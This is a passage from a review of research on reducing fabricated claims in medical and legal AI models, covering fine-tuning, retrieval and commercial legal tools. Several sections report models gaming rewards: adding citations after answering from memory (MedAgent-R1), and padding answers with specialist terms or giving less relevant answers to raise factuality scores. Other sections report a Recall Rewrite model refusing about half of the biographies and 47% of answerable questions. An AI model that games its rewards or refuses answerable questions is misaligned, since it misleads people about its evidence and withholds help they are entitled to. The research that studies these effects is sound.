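| Biographies: Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 56.2% |
| Varied subjects: ordinary fine-tuning | 2 | 8,059 | about 2,500 | 76.6% |
| Varied subjects: low-probability claims removed | 0 | 8,111 | about 1,900 | 81.2% |
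| Varied subjects: Recall Rewrite | 55 | 6,157 | about 1,200 | 84.2% |

On biographies, Recall Rewrite removed almost 80% of the unsupported claims but also half of the supported ones, because the model declined to write biographies for half of the people. The biographies it did write contained about ten supported claims each, as many as after ordinary fine-tuning, and about eight unsupported claims instead of 18. This comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because the people it declined to write about were mostly ones that the ordinarily fine-tuned model got wrong.

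Becker and colleagues also report a score that counts every refusal as fully supported. It rose from 34 to 76 on biographies, but refusals alone contributed 50 of those 76 points. The results from removing low-probability claims are better evidence that training can reduce errors without reducing the number of true claims a model makes. Unsupported claims fell by about a third on biographies and a quarter on varied subjects, while the number of supported claims barely changed.

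In another experiment, the researchers varied the share of known claims in the training answers while keeping the same prompts and the same 302 refusals. The model trained only on known claims wrote biographies in which 51.8% of claims were supported, compared with 39.5% when half the training claims were known and 39.1% when none were. It refused to write 214 of the 500 biographies, while the model trained only on unknown claims refused four. Examples of refusal seem to teach a model little about abstaining if its other training answers go beyond what it knows. The training answers did not contain equal numbers of claims, which may explain part of the difference.

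A model that abstains more often does not necessarily abstain at the right times. On a test in which half of the questions mention nonexistent things, the model trained with Recall Rewrite refused 79% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 51% after ordinary fine-tuning. It also refused 47% of the answerable ones, compared with 24%, as calculated from the published precision and recall. Overall accuracy rose by only three points on this test, rose by four on a second test of this kind and fell by two on a third, so much of the change is an increase in refusals whether or not the question can be answered.

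The researchers used different checkers for training and testing. GPT-5-mini selected training claims based on what the base model could recall, while other OpenAI models graded the test answers against Wikipedia or Google results. Becker and colleagues also tried training on the base model's own claims after GPT-4o-mini had checked them against Wikipedia. This method was closer to how they graded the biographies, but it worked less well than Recall Rewrite (42.3% supported).

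A hospital that used Recall Rewrite on its own protocols would lose most of what it wanted to teach, because the base model could not recall them. The hospital would have to supply the protocols through retrieval and use fine-tuning only to shape how the model answers.

A model that summarises documents needs a different filter, since its training summaries should contain only what the documents support. A doctor's discharge summary may mention something the patient said at the bedside that isn't in the notes. A model trained to produce that summary from those notes learns to add details without a source. Becker and colleagues cite 2025 work by Thulke and colleagues, who removed training examples unfaithful to the retrieved documents and found that the model's answers became more faithful. Hospitals could clean their training summaries in the same way, although that result doesn't show how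 much clinical summaries would improve.

### Correcting false questions about medical images

Training can also target one kind of fabrication. In *MedHallTune*, Yan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained image models to correct users who describe something that isn't in the picture. They had GPT-4o write about a million questions and answers for 100,000 images from medical articles. Around half of the questions are misleading. One, about a photograph of leg surgery, asks whether the green draping is a sign of contamination, and the target answer is that draping keeps the area sterile. The other half are ordinary questions, which keep the model from learning to deny everything.

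The researchers first tested existing models on 2,238 questions about 200 other images. GPT-4o rated the clinical accuracy of each answer from 1 to 10. On ordinary questions, open general models averaged 6.01 and open medical models 5.57. On misleading questions, open general models averaged 4.36, open medical models 4.41, and commercial models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 averaged 5.43. Several early medical models pulled their group's average down, while newer ones often matched or beat the best open general models. These averages compare mostly unrelated models, but they suggest that the poor results Cao and Peng found for two small medical models don't hold for medical image models in general.

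Yan and colleagues then tuned five models with low-rank adapters. Each cell gives the accuracy rating before and after tuning.

| Model | Type | Ordinary questions | Misleading questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med-v1.5-7B | Medical | 6.28, 6.67 | 5.03, 5.92 |
| InternVL-v1.5-4B | General | 6.02, 6.61 | 4.25, 5.01 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | General | 6.03, 6.49 | 4.82, 4.97 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | General | 5.95, 6.56 | 4.21, 4.68 |
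| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | General | 6.12, 6.17 | 4.28, 5.29 |

All five improved on both kinds of question. LLaVA-Med gained most on questions about objects that were not in the image (4.69 to 6.25), the type closest to fabrication, and least on questions that distorted medical knowledge (5.40 to 5.72). GPT-4o's rating for the detail in its answers to misleading questions also rose, from 4.84 to 5.88, so it did not improve by saying less. Its answers were still not fully reliable, since a rating of 5 or 6 means generally accurate with some minor errors or omissions.

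GPT-4o wrote the training answers and the reference answers and also graded the test, so the models' scores might have risen because they learned to write like GPT-4o. Two further checks make this less likely to be the main reason. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the same answers, LLaVA-Med's rating on misleading questions rose from 4.91 to 5.86, about as much as under GPT-4o's grading. LLaVA-Med also improved slightly more on misleading questions when tuned on 10,000 examples written by Gemini 2.5 Pro than on 10,000 from GPT-4o.

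The tuned models also did better on most of five other sets of medical image questions. However, InternVL2.5's scores fell from 45.5% to 38.1% on one set of open-ended questions and from 57.9% to 50.7% on another benchmark, although the researchers describe the gains as consistent across most datasets. These sets measure accuracy on ordinary questions, so Cao and Peng's trap questions would be a better test of whether the models can resist false assumptions written by someone else.

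### Rewarding supported answers

Developers of medical AI often use reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) found in *MedAgent-R1* that this can increase fabrication. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model to search medical guidelines, a drug database and PubMed, list its evidence with citations, and then answer an exam question. They counted a claim as fabricated if it had no citation or if none of its cited passages supported it. Their definition is broader than fabrication in the strict sense because it includes true claims that the model recalled from memory.

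| Training | Exam accuracy | Fabricated claims | Match with physicians' evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 69.6% | 16.5% | 65.1 |
| Then rewards for correct answers | 74.6% | 31.8% | 58.7 |
| Then rewards for correct, supported answers | 75.1% | 4.7% | 82.6 |

Rewarding a model for correct answers improved its accuracy by five points but almost doubled its fabrication rate. The model had learned to answer from memory and add citations afterwards. When the researchers replaced its search results with irrelevant passages, its accuracy fell by only about five points, compared with 17 for the model rewarded for supported answers.

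The better reward depends on a condition, or gate:

reward = C × G + 0.5F + 0.2V − 0.1L

C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. G is 1 only if every claim cites a passage that supports it. F is the average strength of that support, or −0.5 if any claim fails. V is the share of searches that return relevant passages, and L is the number of searches divided by eight, the maximum allowed. A correct answer with one unsupported claim therefore gets no credit for being correct and loses a quarter of a point. When the researchers removed the gate (G) but still rewarded support, the fabrication rate rose from 4.7% to 12.8%.

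The last column of the table shows a sharp rise in how well the model's evidence matches the claims that physicians thought an answer should contain. The model's sentences also named slightly more specific medical terms than those of the model rewarded only for correct answers, so the improvement did not come from saying less.

Chen and colleagues trained with one checking model and tested with another, GPT-5.5. Two physicians who reviewed 300 claims found a similar gap between the models trained with the two rewards. The benefit extended to open-ended patient consultations, where the safety score was 64.5 out of 100, compared with 51.3 for the model rewarded only for correct answers. But the model could search in every test, so the study doesn't show whether it would invent less when answering from memory.

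When a model is rewarded for factuality, it can also raise its score by giving less relevant answers (*Learning to Reason for Factuality*, 2025). In *MedFact-R1* (2025), a study of a medical image model, the "fact" reward did less than its name suggests, mainly adding specialist terms to the answers. Rewarding correct diagnoses and a simple output format had already raised the F1 score by 10.56 points.

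In *Baichuan-M3*, Dou, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent such problems in a medical model with 235 billion parameters. During training, software split each answer into claims, and a search agent labelled each one supported, refuted or uncertain. The penalty for refuted and uncertain claims gave more weight to those central to the answer, so that the model could not offset its errors by adding trivial true claims. The penalty stayed close to zero until an answer scored 0.75 out of 1 for medical quality, and reached full strength at about 0.95. In a separate comparison, a constant penalty reduced false claims by a similar amount but badly damaged the model's medical reasoning. With no penalty, the hallucination rate rose during training, much as fabrication did when Chen and colleagues rewarded only correct answers.

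In the final test, the factuality reward cut the share of refuted claims from 4.68% to 2.45% and the share of uncertain ones from 3.64% to 2.07%. The score on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, fell only slightly, from 66.2 to 65.1, so the model probably did not achieve this by leaving out much useful advice. The model answered without search tools, so this is the most direct evidence that a factuality reward can reduce the false medical statements a model makes from memory. However, the test used a stricter version of the checking system used in training. GPT-5.2, a general model, had about the same share of refuted claims (2.37%) and a somewhat higher share of uncertain ones (2.78%).

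Dou and colleagues also probed the model's knowledge directly and compared its apparent beliefs with its false claims. After the factuality training, 44.9% of the false claims matched those beliefs, a larger share than before. The training had mostly removed errors that contradicted what the model already knew. Correcting the mistaken beliefs would require new knowledge, through further training or retrieval.

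## Fine-tuning, retrieval and prompting tested side by side

Retrieval can correct a model's factual errors without further training by supplying the right text. Prompting can make a model decline to answer when it hasn't learned the answer and has no text that contains it. Few published trials compare these methods with fine-tuning using the same model and questions, and most of those measure accuracy rather than fabrication.

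### Four versions of one model

*Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support* (Prabha, Collaco and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the most complete trials. It compared four versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on patients' questions about recovering from surgery. The first was the unmodified base model. The second was fine-tuned with adapters on 450 questions with expert answers. The third received 20 passages per question from about 360 pages of patient education material, and the fourth combined fine-tuning with retrieval.

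The test had 150 questions: 100 routine ones, 20 about emergencies and 30 unrelated to surgery, which the model was supposed to decline. A larger Gemini model compared each answer with a reference answer and rated it for hallucination from 1 (none detected) to 5 (severe unsupported content). A clinician who did not know which version had produced the answers also rated them.

| | Base model | Fine-tuned | Retrieval | Both |
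|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, rated by Gemini | 2.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Hallucination, rated by clinician | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Correct on 120 postoperative questions | 85.0% | 90.8% | 91.7% | 96.7% |
| Declined 30 unrelated questions | 0 | 30 | 27 | 30 |
| Average length in words | 562 | 105 | 113 | 145 |

All three modified versions had significantly lower hallucination ratings than the base model, and none differed significantly from the others. But the trial was too small to show that they perform equally well. A rough calculation from the spread of the ratings suggests that 150 questions are enough to reliably detect differences of about a quarter of a point or more, but the modified versions differed by at most 0.2. Prabha and colleagues also caution against reading the result as equivalence.

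The gap between the base model and the other versions is also hard to interpret. The base model received only the question, while the others also had instructions to decline unrelated questions and escalate emergencies. If Gemini gave the worst rating to all 30 of the base model's answers to unrelated questions, the model's other 120 answers averaged about 1.6, so the missing instructions could account for most of the gap. The base model's answers were also about five times as long as the fine-tuned model's, which gave them more opportunities to include claims missing from the reference answers. The researchers had already used the 50 emergency and unrelated questions, word for word, when choosing settings for the modified versions. Testing a fifth version, the base model with the same instructions, would have shown the effect of prompting alone.

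### When the facts are new to the model

Ovadia, Brief and colleagues made an early general comparison in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (2023), using three models with seven billion parameters each. They tested each model with continued pretraining on Wikipedia articles, with retrieval from the same articles, and with both. One test had 910 multiple-choice questions about events in the United States from August to November 2023, after the models' original training text ended. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last two columns are for models trained on ten paraphrases of each passage.

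| Model | Base model | Retrieval | Continued pretraining | With paraphrases | With paraphrases and retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1 | 87.5 | 50.4 | 58.8 | 83.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3 | 58.5 | 21.9 | 39.2 | 52.0 |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6 | 87.6 | 51.1 | 56.6 | 82.6 |

Retrieval raised accuracy by 23 to 42 percentage points, compared with 4 to 11 for training with paraphrases. Training without paraphrases left Llama 2's accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing. All three models did worse with training and retrieval together than with retrieval alone.

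Ovadia and colleagues also tested older subjects, such as anatomy and astronomy, which probably appeared in the models' pretraining data. Retrieval beat continued pretraining in 28 of 30 comparisons. Adding continued pretraining to retrieval raised accuracy in eight of the 30, lowered it in 17 and made no difference in five.

The design favoured retrieval somewhat. The researchers wrote each current-events question from a passage in the collection, so the right passage was always available. They also tried supplying different numbers of passages, and the main results appear to use whichever number worked best. Mistral's anatomy score, for example, ranged from 61.5% to 68.1%, and the main comparison lists the higher figure. The training was also light. When Tang and colleagues trained a model on thousands of rewrites of each passage, it answered as well from memory as it did with the documents.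 The 2023 results are therefore good evidence against brief training as a way to add facts, but weaker evidence against training in general. They also provide little direct evidence about fabrication, because the questions were multiple-choice.

Fine-tuned models can also fail on cases that their training examples did not cover. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases*, a systematic review, describes a fine-tuned model, MINT, whose first diagnosis was right in 47.6% of cases when the disease appeared in its training set, but in only 7.0% when it did not. A system with retrieval did better on the unfamiliar diseases, but still got only 13.8% right.

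Fine-tuning seems more useful when the model has to extract an answer that is already in the text. *Challenges and Opportunities in Causality Analysis Using Large Language Models* reviews work on questions about causes and effects in financial documents. That work found that better prompts and worked examples helped somewhat, but the models still hallucinated, and fine-tuning was essential for minimising this. This training taught the models to answer from a text, so they did not have to memorise new facts.

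### Supplying the right document

Retrieval works best when the software is very unlikely to fetch the wrong document. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of retrieval with Qwen3-14B, an open model running on a Shanghai hospital's own server. The model reviewed 213 prescriptions twice, once from memory and once with information from each drug's package insert. The software looked up the inserts by drug code, so it did not have to select text by relevance, and the collection covered every drug in the test.

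Senior pharmacists counted a statement as a hallucination if it contradicted the insert or established clinical guidance. They found hallucinations in 42 prescriptions (19.7%) when the model did not have the inserts and in 10 (4.7%) when it did. The model raised almost as many flags with the inserts (94) as without them (101), so the improvement did not come from flagging less. The share of flags that were hallucinations fell from 42% to 11%.

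The inserts reduced some errors much more than others. Without them, the model gave wrong dosing advice in 19 cases, invented drug interactions in 16 and stated false indications (uses for a drug) in seven. With them, ten hallucinations remained, eight of which concerned interactions. Invented interactions fell by about half, while the other errors fell from 26 to two. A dose usually appears in a single insert, but the model has to combine several inserts to judge an interaction. Most of the remaining interaction errors were in prescriptions for more than two drugs.

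Liu and colleagues counted only hallucinations in the problems the model raised, so they missed any in its reasons for approving a prescription. None of the prescriptions contained a clinically significant interaction, so the study can't show whether the model would detect one. The study also didn't compare retrieval with a fine-tuned version of the model.

Two junior pharmacists judged 97.2% of prescriptions correctly with the model's help and 82.6% without it, but they accepted five of the model's 15 false alarms.

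### When the search finds nothing useful

Wind, Sopa and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on 104 multiple-choice radiology questions in *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models*. The models answered without documents, with the results of a single search, or with a report from a multi-step search. The multi-step search looked for evidence on each answer option in Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference.

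Average accuracy was 67% without documents, 69% with a single search and 75% with the multi-step search. The single search lowered the scores of eight models and left two unchanged, though many of these drops were small enough to be due to chance.

A radiologist judged the multi-step reports relevant for 48 of the 104 questions (46%). Any incorrect or off-topic content disqualified a report. On those 48 questions, the reports raised average accuracy from 68% to 81%. The overall figures imply a gain of only about four points on the other 56. *Ruling Out to Rule In* (2026) cites earlier work in which the relevance of retrieved text on medical benchmarks was as low as 22%.

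When the report was not relevant, the models still answered about 70% of questions correctly, presumably from memory or by reasoning through the options. This is harmless in a multiple-choice test, but in a clinical summary with citations, a model that answers from memory may cite a passage that doesn't support its claim, as the search model in *MedAgent-R1* did when it was trained with rewards only for correct answers.

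### When the passage is wrong or the model misreads it

A search can also return unreliable text on the right topic. In *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting*, Masanneck, Epping and colleagues (2025) put 130 neurology questions to three versions of the web search assistant Perplexity. Restricting the search to two websites with professional neurology guidelines and journals raised correct answers from 60% to 78% in the weakest version, and from about 80% to 88% or 89% in the other two. The weakest version's answers had half the odds of a better rating when they cited at least one nonprofessional source, such as a blog or news site. The researchers based the questions on guidelines from those two sites, so the gain may be smaller when nobody knows in advance where the answer is.

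The best search method can depend on the model it is paired with. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) combined two search methods, one that matches keywords and one that matches meaning, with four models and tested them on European data protection law and Luxembourg civil law. Between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one unsupported or contradicted claim. With GPT-5 on data protection questions, the rate was 20.1% with keyword search and 36.2% with search by meaning. With Mixtral on civil law, it was 41.1% with keyword search and 13.7% with search by meaning. A law firm that changes its search method or model can't assume that the old error rate still applies.

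Longer answers also give a model more chances to hallucinate. GPT-5 with keyword search made about 18 claims per answer on data protection law. On average, only 1.5% of its claims were hallucinated, but a fifth of its answers contained at least one.

These rates need some caution. Das and colleagues report a stricter count that includes only contradicted claims. It should never exceed the broader count if both use the same evidence, but for GPT-5 with keyword search on civil law it is twice as high (16.6% of answers versus 8.3%). The study also didn't test the models without retrieval, so it can't show how many errors retrieval prevented.

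Even with relevant evidence, a model can get the answer wrong. In the radiology study, this happened on about a fifth of the 48 questions with relevant reports. OpenAI's o3 got two wrong, while the smallest Qwen model got 27 wrong. Wind and colleagues call these errors hallucinations, though choosing the wrong diagnosis from a list is an ordinary error. They found that some models followed a familiar diagnostic pattern without checking the evidence, while others interpreted each finding correctly but failed to combine them.

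*SoK* (2026), a survey of retrieval systems, adds that a retrieved passage may be on the right topic but lack the necessary fact, that documents may conflict, and that models may overlook text in the middle of a long prompt. In systems that search repeatedly, an early false claim can also misdirect later steps.

Adding retrieved examples to the prompt can make a model less accurate. In *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to identify where in the brain a seizure began from a description of its signs. They then added three similar solved cases to each prompt and shuffled the order of the possible regions. Accuracy rose by eight points in Mistral 7B but fell by 18 in OpenBioLLM-8B and nine in Med42-8B, the only two medical models in the test. Shuffling alone hardly changed OpenBioLLM's results, so the examples probably caused most of its decline.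 Part of the problem was formatting, since OpenBioLLM gave no valid answer for 12.5% of the descriptions. The researchers did not test the models that the two medical ones were built on, so the decline may not be due to medical training.

Yuan and colleagues also describe two earlier trials with opposite results. In one, retrieval eliminated hallucinations from a model's advice on contrast agents for medical scans. In the other, on antibiotics to prevent heart infections, retrieval made two commercial models less accurate and had almost no effect on a third model.

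Another approach is to retrieve documents after the model has answered and use them to correct the answer. Masimov and colleagues had a smaller model check each claim in GPT-5.4's cardiology answers against passages from the guidelines. The system then rewrote the claims that failed. A single run caught 36% to 41% of the true hallucinations, while three runs together caught 71% to 80%. But the corrections introduced 35% of the genuine errors in the final answers.

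### Examples and statutes in the prompt

Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, separated the effect of sample answers from that of statutes. Three models answered 21 essay questions from the Japanese bar exam under three conditions: with the question alone, with sample answers from earlier exams added, and with both the sample answers and the relevant statutes added.

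A law graduate checked every reference to a law or precedent. A reference counted as false if it did not match a real law or precedent, or if its quotation contradicted the original. The count therefore includes misquotations as well as fabrications.

| Model | Question alone | With sample answers | With sample answers and statutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 236 of 681 (34.7%) | 177 of 574 (30.8%) | 126 of 552 (22.8%) |
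| GPT-4o | 12 of 103 (11.7%) | 16 of 139 (11.5%) | 17 of 166 (10.2%) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 21 of 144 (14.6%) | 53 of 301 (17.6%) | 18 of 356 (5.1%) |

Sample answers alone led Claude 3 Opus to cite about twice as much law, and its false references rose from 21 to 53. Its average mark from law professors still increased from 22 to 30 out of 100.

Adding the statutes cut Claude's false references to 18 and raised its mark to 37. GPT-4o's rate of false references fell slightly from the first condition to the last, but the number rose from 12 to 17 because it gave more references overall.

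The researchers supplied statutes but no precedents, so the supplied text could not prevent every kind of false reference. Across all conditions, 67% of references to precedents were false, compared with 15% of references to laws. The researchers also chose the relevant statutes by hand, which is closer to perfect retrieval than to a real search. The three models are older than the strongest ones in the Thai test, which invented almost no statutes even from memory.

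Asking a model for sources creates another opportunity for fabrication. In the seizure study, Qwen2.5-14B always named a source, but only 43% of its sources matched the researchers' bibliography. OpenBioLLM named a source in 13% of its answers, and 93% of those sources matched. That is about 57 unmatched sources per 100 answers for Qwen and one per 100 for OpenBioLLM. Some unmatched sources may be real publications missing from the bibliography, and the two models are unrelated, so the difference doesn't show that medical training reduces fabrication.

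Researchers have also tested prompts that don't call for more content. Kim and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning reduced medical hallucinations, and in *LegalCiteBench*, instructions to abstain reduced the number of useless case lists.

### Choosing and combining methods

The effects below come from different tasks and measures, so their sizes can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | What it changes | Measured effect | Characteristic failure |
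|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Weights, especially how the model answers | Postoperative hallucination rating fell from 2.3 to 1.3, partly because of added instructions | Poor answers on cases unlike the training examples |
| Continued pretraining | Weights, including the facts the model can recall | Accuracy on new events rose 4 to 11 points with ten paraphrases | Weak recall of new facts and forgetting of old ones |
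| Retrieval | The text available when the model answers | Prescriptions with hallucinations fell from 19.7% to 4.7% | Irrelevant, unreliable or misread passages |
| Checking after answering | The claims in a finished answer | One run caught 36% to 41% of true hallucinations | Missed errors and harmful corrections |
| Worked examples | The form of the answer and how much it cites | False legal references fell from 34.7% to 30.8% in o3 but rose from 14.6% to 17.6% in Claude 3 Opus | More citations, including more false ones |
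| Instructions to abstain | Readiness to answer | Three models abstained on 2% to 37% of questions about American cases | Lost correct answers, with no new knowledge |

Combining methods makes most sense when each corrects a different failure. If a model lacks a hospital's current drug list, retrieval can supply it. If the model has the list but doesn't use it, fine-tuning on examples that use such documents may help. An instruction to abstain can cover questions about drugs that the list omits. Training a model on facts that retrieval already provides may add little, and in the test on current events it made all three models worse.

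The radiology study is a useful test of the combination because it includes two sizes of MedGemma and their Gemma 3 base models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | No documents | Single search | Multi-step search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 46 | 53 | 62 |
| MedGemma 4B | 56 | 52 | 66 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 65 | 66 | 76 |
| MedGemma 27B | 71 | 75 | 81 |

At both sizes, the medical model with multi-step search did best, but it beat the base model with the same search by only five of the 104 questions, which could be due to chance. When it had relevant evidence, the larger medical model got three of the 48 questions wrong, compared with seven for its base model. With a single search, the smaller medical model lost its advantage. Medical training and retrieval can therefore complement each other, but a poor search can cancel the benefit of the training.

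The combination also has drawbacks. Multi-step search raised the average response time from 54 to 324 seconds, and it did not significantly improve the accuracy of the largest general models. A hospital that must run a small model locally has more reason to accept the delay than one that can use a leading commercial model.

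## Fabrication by specialist tools in clinics and courts

Lawyers and doctors usually use products that combine a model with search, hidden instructions and software that filters the answers. Only some of these models have had domain adaptation, and suppliers rarely say which. Testing a product can therefore show how often it is wrong, but usually not whether domain adaptation made it better or worse.

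### Commercial legal research tools

Magesh and colleagues tested three legal research products in spring 2024, when suppliers were advertising them as a way to avoid invented cases. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval cut hallucinations "to nearly zero".

The researchers registered 202 questions in advance so that they could not select questions the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, including some from a bar exam course. Seventy depended on a place or a date, such as whether a later court had overruled a case. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise.

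The researchers graded every answer by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was wrong or wrongly sourced, and as incomplete if it was a refusal or a correct statement without a source. Another grader marked 48 of the answers again without seeing the first marks and agreed on 85% of them. The last column of the table shows hallucinated answers as a share of all complete answers.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
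|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 17% | about 46% |

Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about the same share of questions as Lexis+ AI, but it failed to give a complete answer to most questions because it searches only a collection of practice guides. Nearly half of its complete answers contained a hallucination.

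The researchers also put the same questions to GPT-4, a general model from OpenAI, which had to answer from memory. It hallucinated on 43% of them, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Westlaw's tool appears to run on GPT-4, so the ten-point gap between them is a rough guide to how much retrieval and Thomson Reuters' other engineering helped. The comparison is rough because Westlaw's tool may have used a different version of GPT-4, and because the researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which discourages abstention. The gap is weak evidence about domain adaptation, since the suppliers credited retrieval for their tools' accuracy.

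Inventions seem to have been a small part of the problem. Of the ten Westlaw tool errors that Magesh and colleagues describe in detail, one is the nonexistent paragraph of the bankruptcy rules, and the other nine misdescribe real law. In four, the tool stated the opposite of what a court had decided. In another, it said that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on federal law, which no state court can do. The ten are not a random sample, but they suggest how a supplier could truthfully say that its tool almost never invents a case even if a third of its answers contain a hallucination.

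### How the suppliers replied

The first version of the study covered only Ask Practical Law AI and Lexis+ AI because Thomson Reuters had refused the researchers access to the Westlaw tool three times. The company then complained that Ask Practical Law AI was not intended for researching primary law, the legal technology site LawSites (2024) reported. It gave the researchers access to the Westlaw tool, which hallucinated about twice as often as either of the other tools.

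Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests showed an accuracy of about 90%. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024), it had used hundreds of real research questions, with two lawyers grading each answer and a more senior one settling disagreements. Lerner reported for Law360 Pulse that LexisNexis also said its internal research showed a lower hallucination rate than the Stanford study did. LexisNexis still publicised the study's finding that its tool had beaten Ask Practical Law AI.

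The figures of 42% and 90% for the same tool could both be correct. Thomson Reuters based its questions on how customers use the product, while Magesh and colleagues included some they expected to be difficult and counted an answer as accurate only if it had a supporting citation. Difficult questions can't explain the whole gap, because hallucination rates were also high on the general research questions. Outsiders would need the company's questions and grades to settle the matter. LawSites quotes the researchers' complaint that legal AI suppliers publish few details about their models and no benchmark results.

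### Newer tests of legal products

Suppliers have revised their products since the 2024 results. In *VLAIR* (2025), a comparison by the benchmarking company Vals AI, lawyers and law librarians graded answers to about 200 questions from American law firms without knowing which product had written them. Three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) averaged 80% for accuracy, as did ChatGPT with web search. The legal products scored six points higher than ChatGPT for the quality of their sources.

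This evidence can help a firm decide whether a specialist product is worth paying for, and it suggests that by mid-2025 the main advantage of these products was in their sources. It is less useful on fabrication, because the scores do not separate invented authorities from weak ones. When ChatGPT could not find a judgment, it sometimes said so and then answered from memory, and graders could give such answers partial credit. Suppliers could also withdraw their products before publication. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* reports that all the market leaders were missing, so the results may make legal products as a group look better than they are.

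*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested the market leaders on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance in the 50 states, such as whether a state lets people keep their benefits while starting a business. The answer key was a set of tables that lawyers at the US Department of Labor had spent months compiling. Westlaw's survey tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%, while an ordinary retrieval system in earlier work had scored up to 70%.

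The two products failed in opposite ways. Westlaw's tool answered yes 596 times when the government's tables recorded no. The tables had gaps, but only five of the 47 such answers that the researchers checked were right. Lexis+ AI made this mistake only 97 times but found just 29% of the laws in the tables. Westlaw's errors come close to fabrication in the strict sense, because the tool reported programmes that did not exist and cited real but unrelated sections of law for some of them.

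A few features of the study favoured the researchers' own system, STARA, which scored 83%. They corrected its score to 92% after finding that many of its apparent errors were omissions by the government's lawyers, but did not correct the commercial tools' scores in the same way. They also had to shorten the background to each question for Westlaw, which accepts only 300 characters, but not for Lexis+ AI. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about three states at a time instead of all 50, it changed its answer to 12 of 24 questions.

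A product's error rate also depends on what its users do with the answers. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in which 127 law students completed six legal tasks with no AI, with OpenAI's general model o1-preview, or with Vincent AI, a legal product that uses retrieval. According to LawSites (2025), the finished work contained three hallucinations with Vincent AI and 11 with o1-preview. If the two tools were equally prone to hallucinate and students used them equally often, a split at least that uneven would still happen about 6% of the time. The trial is modest evidence that the legal product led to fewer hallucinations. However, o1-preview deepened the students' legal analysis more than Vincent AI did.

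### Invented cases across eight generations of ChatGPT

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested whether invented citations disappear as general models improve, as many lawyers expect. They used eight models that had each been the default in free ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in late 2025. They gave each model 92 requests for legal documents like those in which courts had found invented citations, and looked up more than 8,000 of the resulting case citations in Westlaw and CourtListener, a free database of court opinions. A citation counted as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if its name and its volume and page number referred to different cases.

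The share of citations that were fabricated fell from around 25% in GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% in a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% in GPT-5.1. The increase was statistically significant (p = 0.001). One possible reason is that newer models cite more obscure cases, which are harder to recall. Other opinions had cited the typical case named by GPT-3.5 more than 500 times, compared with 105 times for one GPT-4o model.

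Newer models also put more citations in each document. If a model invents a fraction r of its citations, and each error is independent of the others, the chance that a document with n citations contains at least one invention is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

The documents in this study had about 11 citations on average. A document with 11 citations has about a 13% chance of containing at least one error at GPT-4o's rate, and about a 53% chance at GPT-5.1's. Errors probably cluster in certain documents, which would lower both figures, but a small error rate per citation can still leave a lawyer with many documents to correct.

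The rise in fabrication from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1, which is now a year old, may not have continued. In the Thai test, the strongest models of 2026 invented almost no statutes, even from memory. But this doesn't show that current chatbots have stopped inventing American cases, because the test covered statutes, and models seem to get cases wrong more often, as they did in the Japanese bar exam study.

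In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) tested several newer models on a related problem. Each question quoted a passage from a court opinion that cited another case, and asked the model to pick the holding (a statement of what a court decided) for which that case was cited. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir had replaced the right holding with a similar one from a different case, so the correct answer was "none of these". Six general models chose a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of these questions. GPT-6 Luna did so in 67%. Most were cheap models running with little or no step-by-step reasoning, and they chose from real holdings instead of inventing any. But the task is much like that of a research tool whose search misses the right case and returns a similar one.

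### Software that checks citations

Liu and colleagues also tested whether AI could catch such errors. They inserted five kinds of error into excerpts from real appeal briefs, added some model-written misdescriptions of cases, and asked several systems to find them. GPT-5 found 58% of the errors without tools and 84% when it could search legal databases and the web. However, only 41% of the passages it flagged with these tools contained an inserted error. Claude Code, an Anthropic product running Claude Opus 4.8, found only 63% of the errors, but 76% of its flags were correct.

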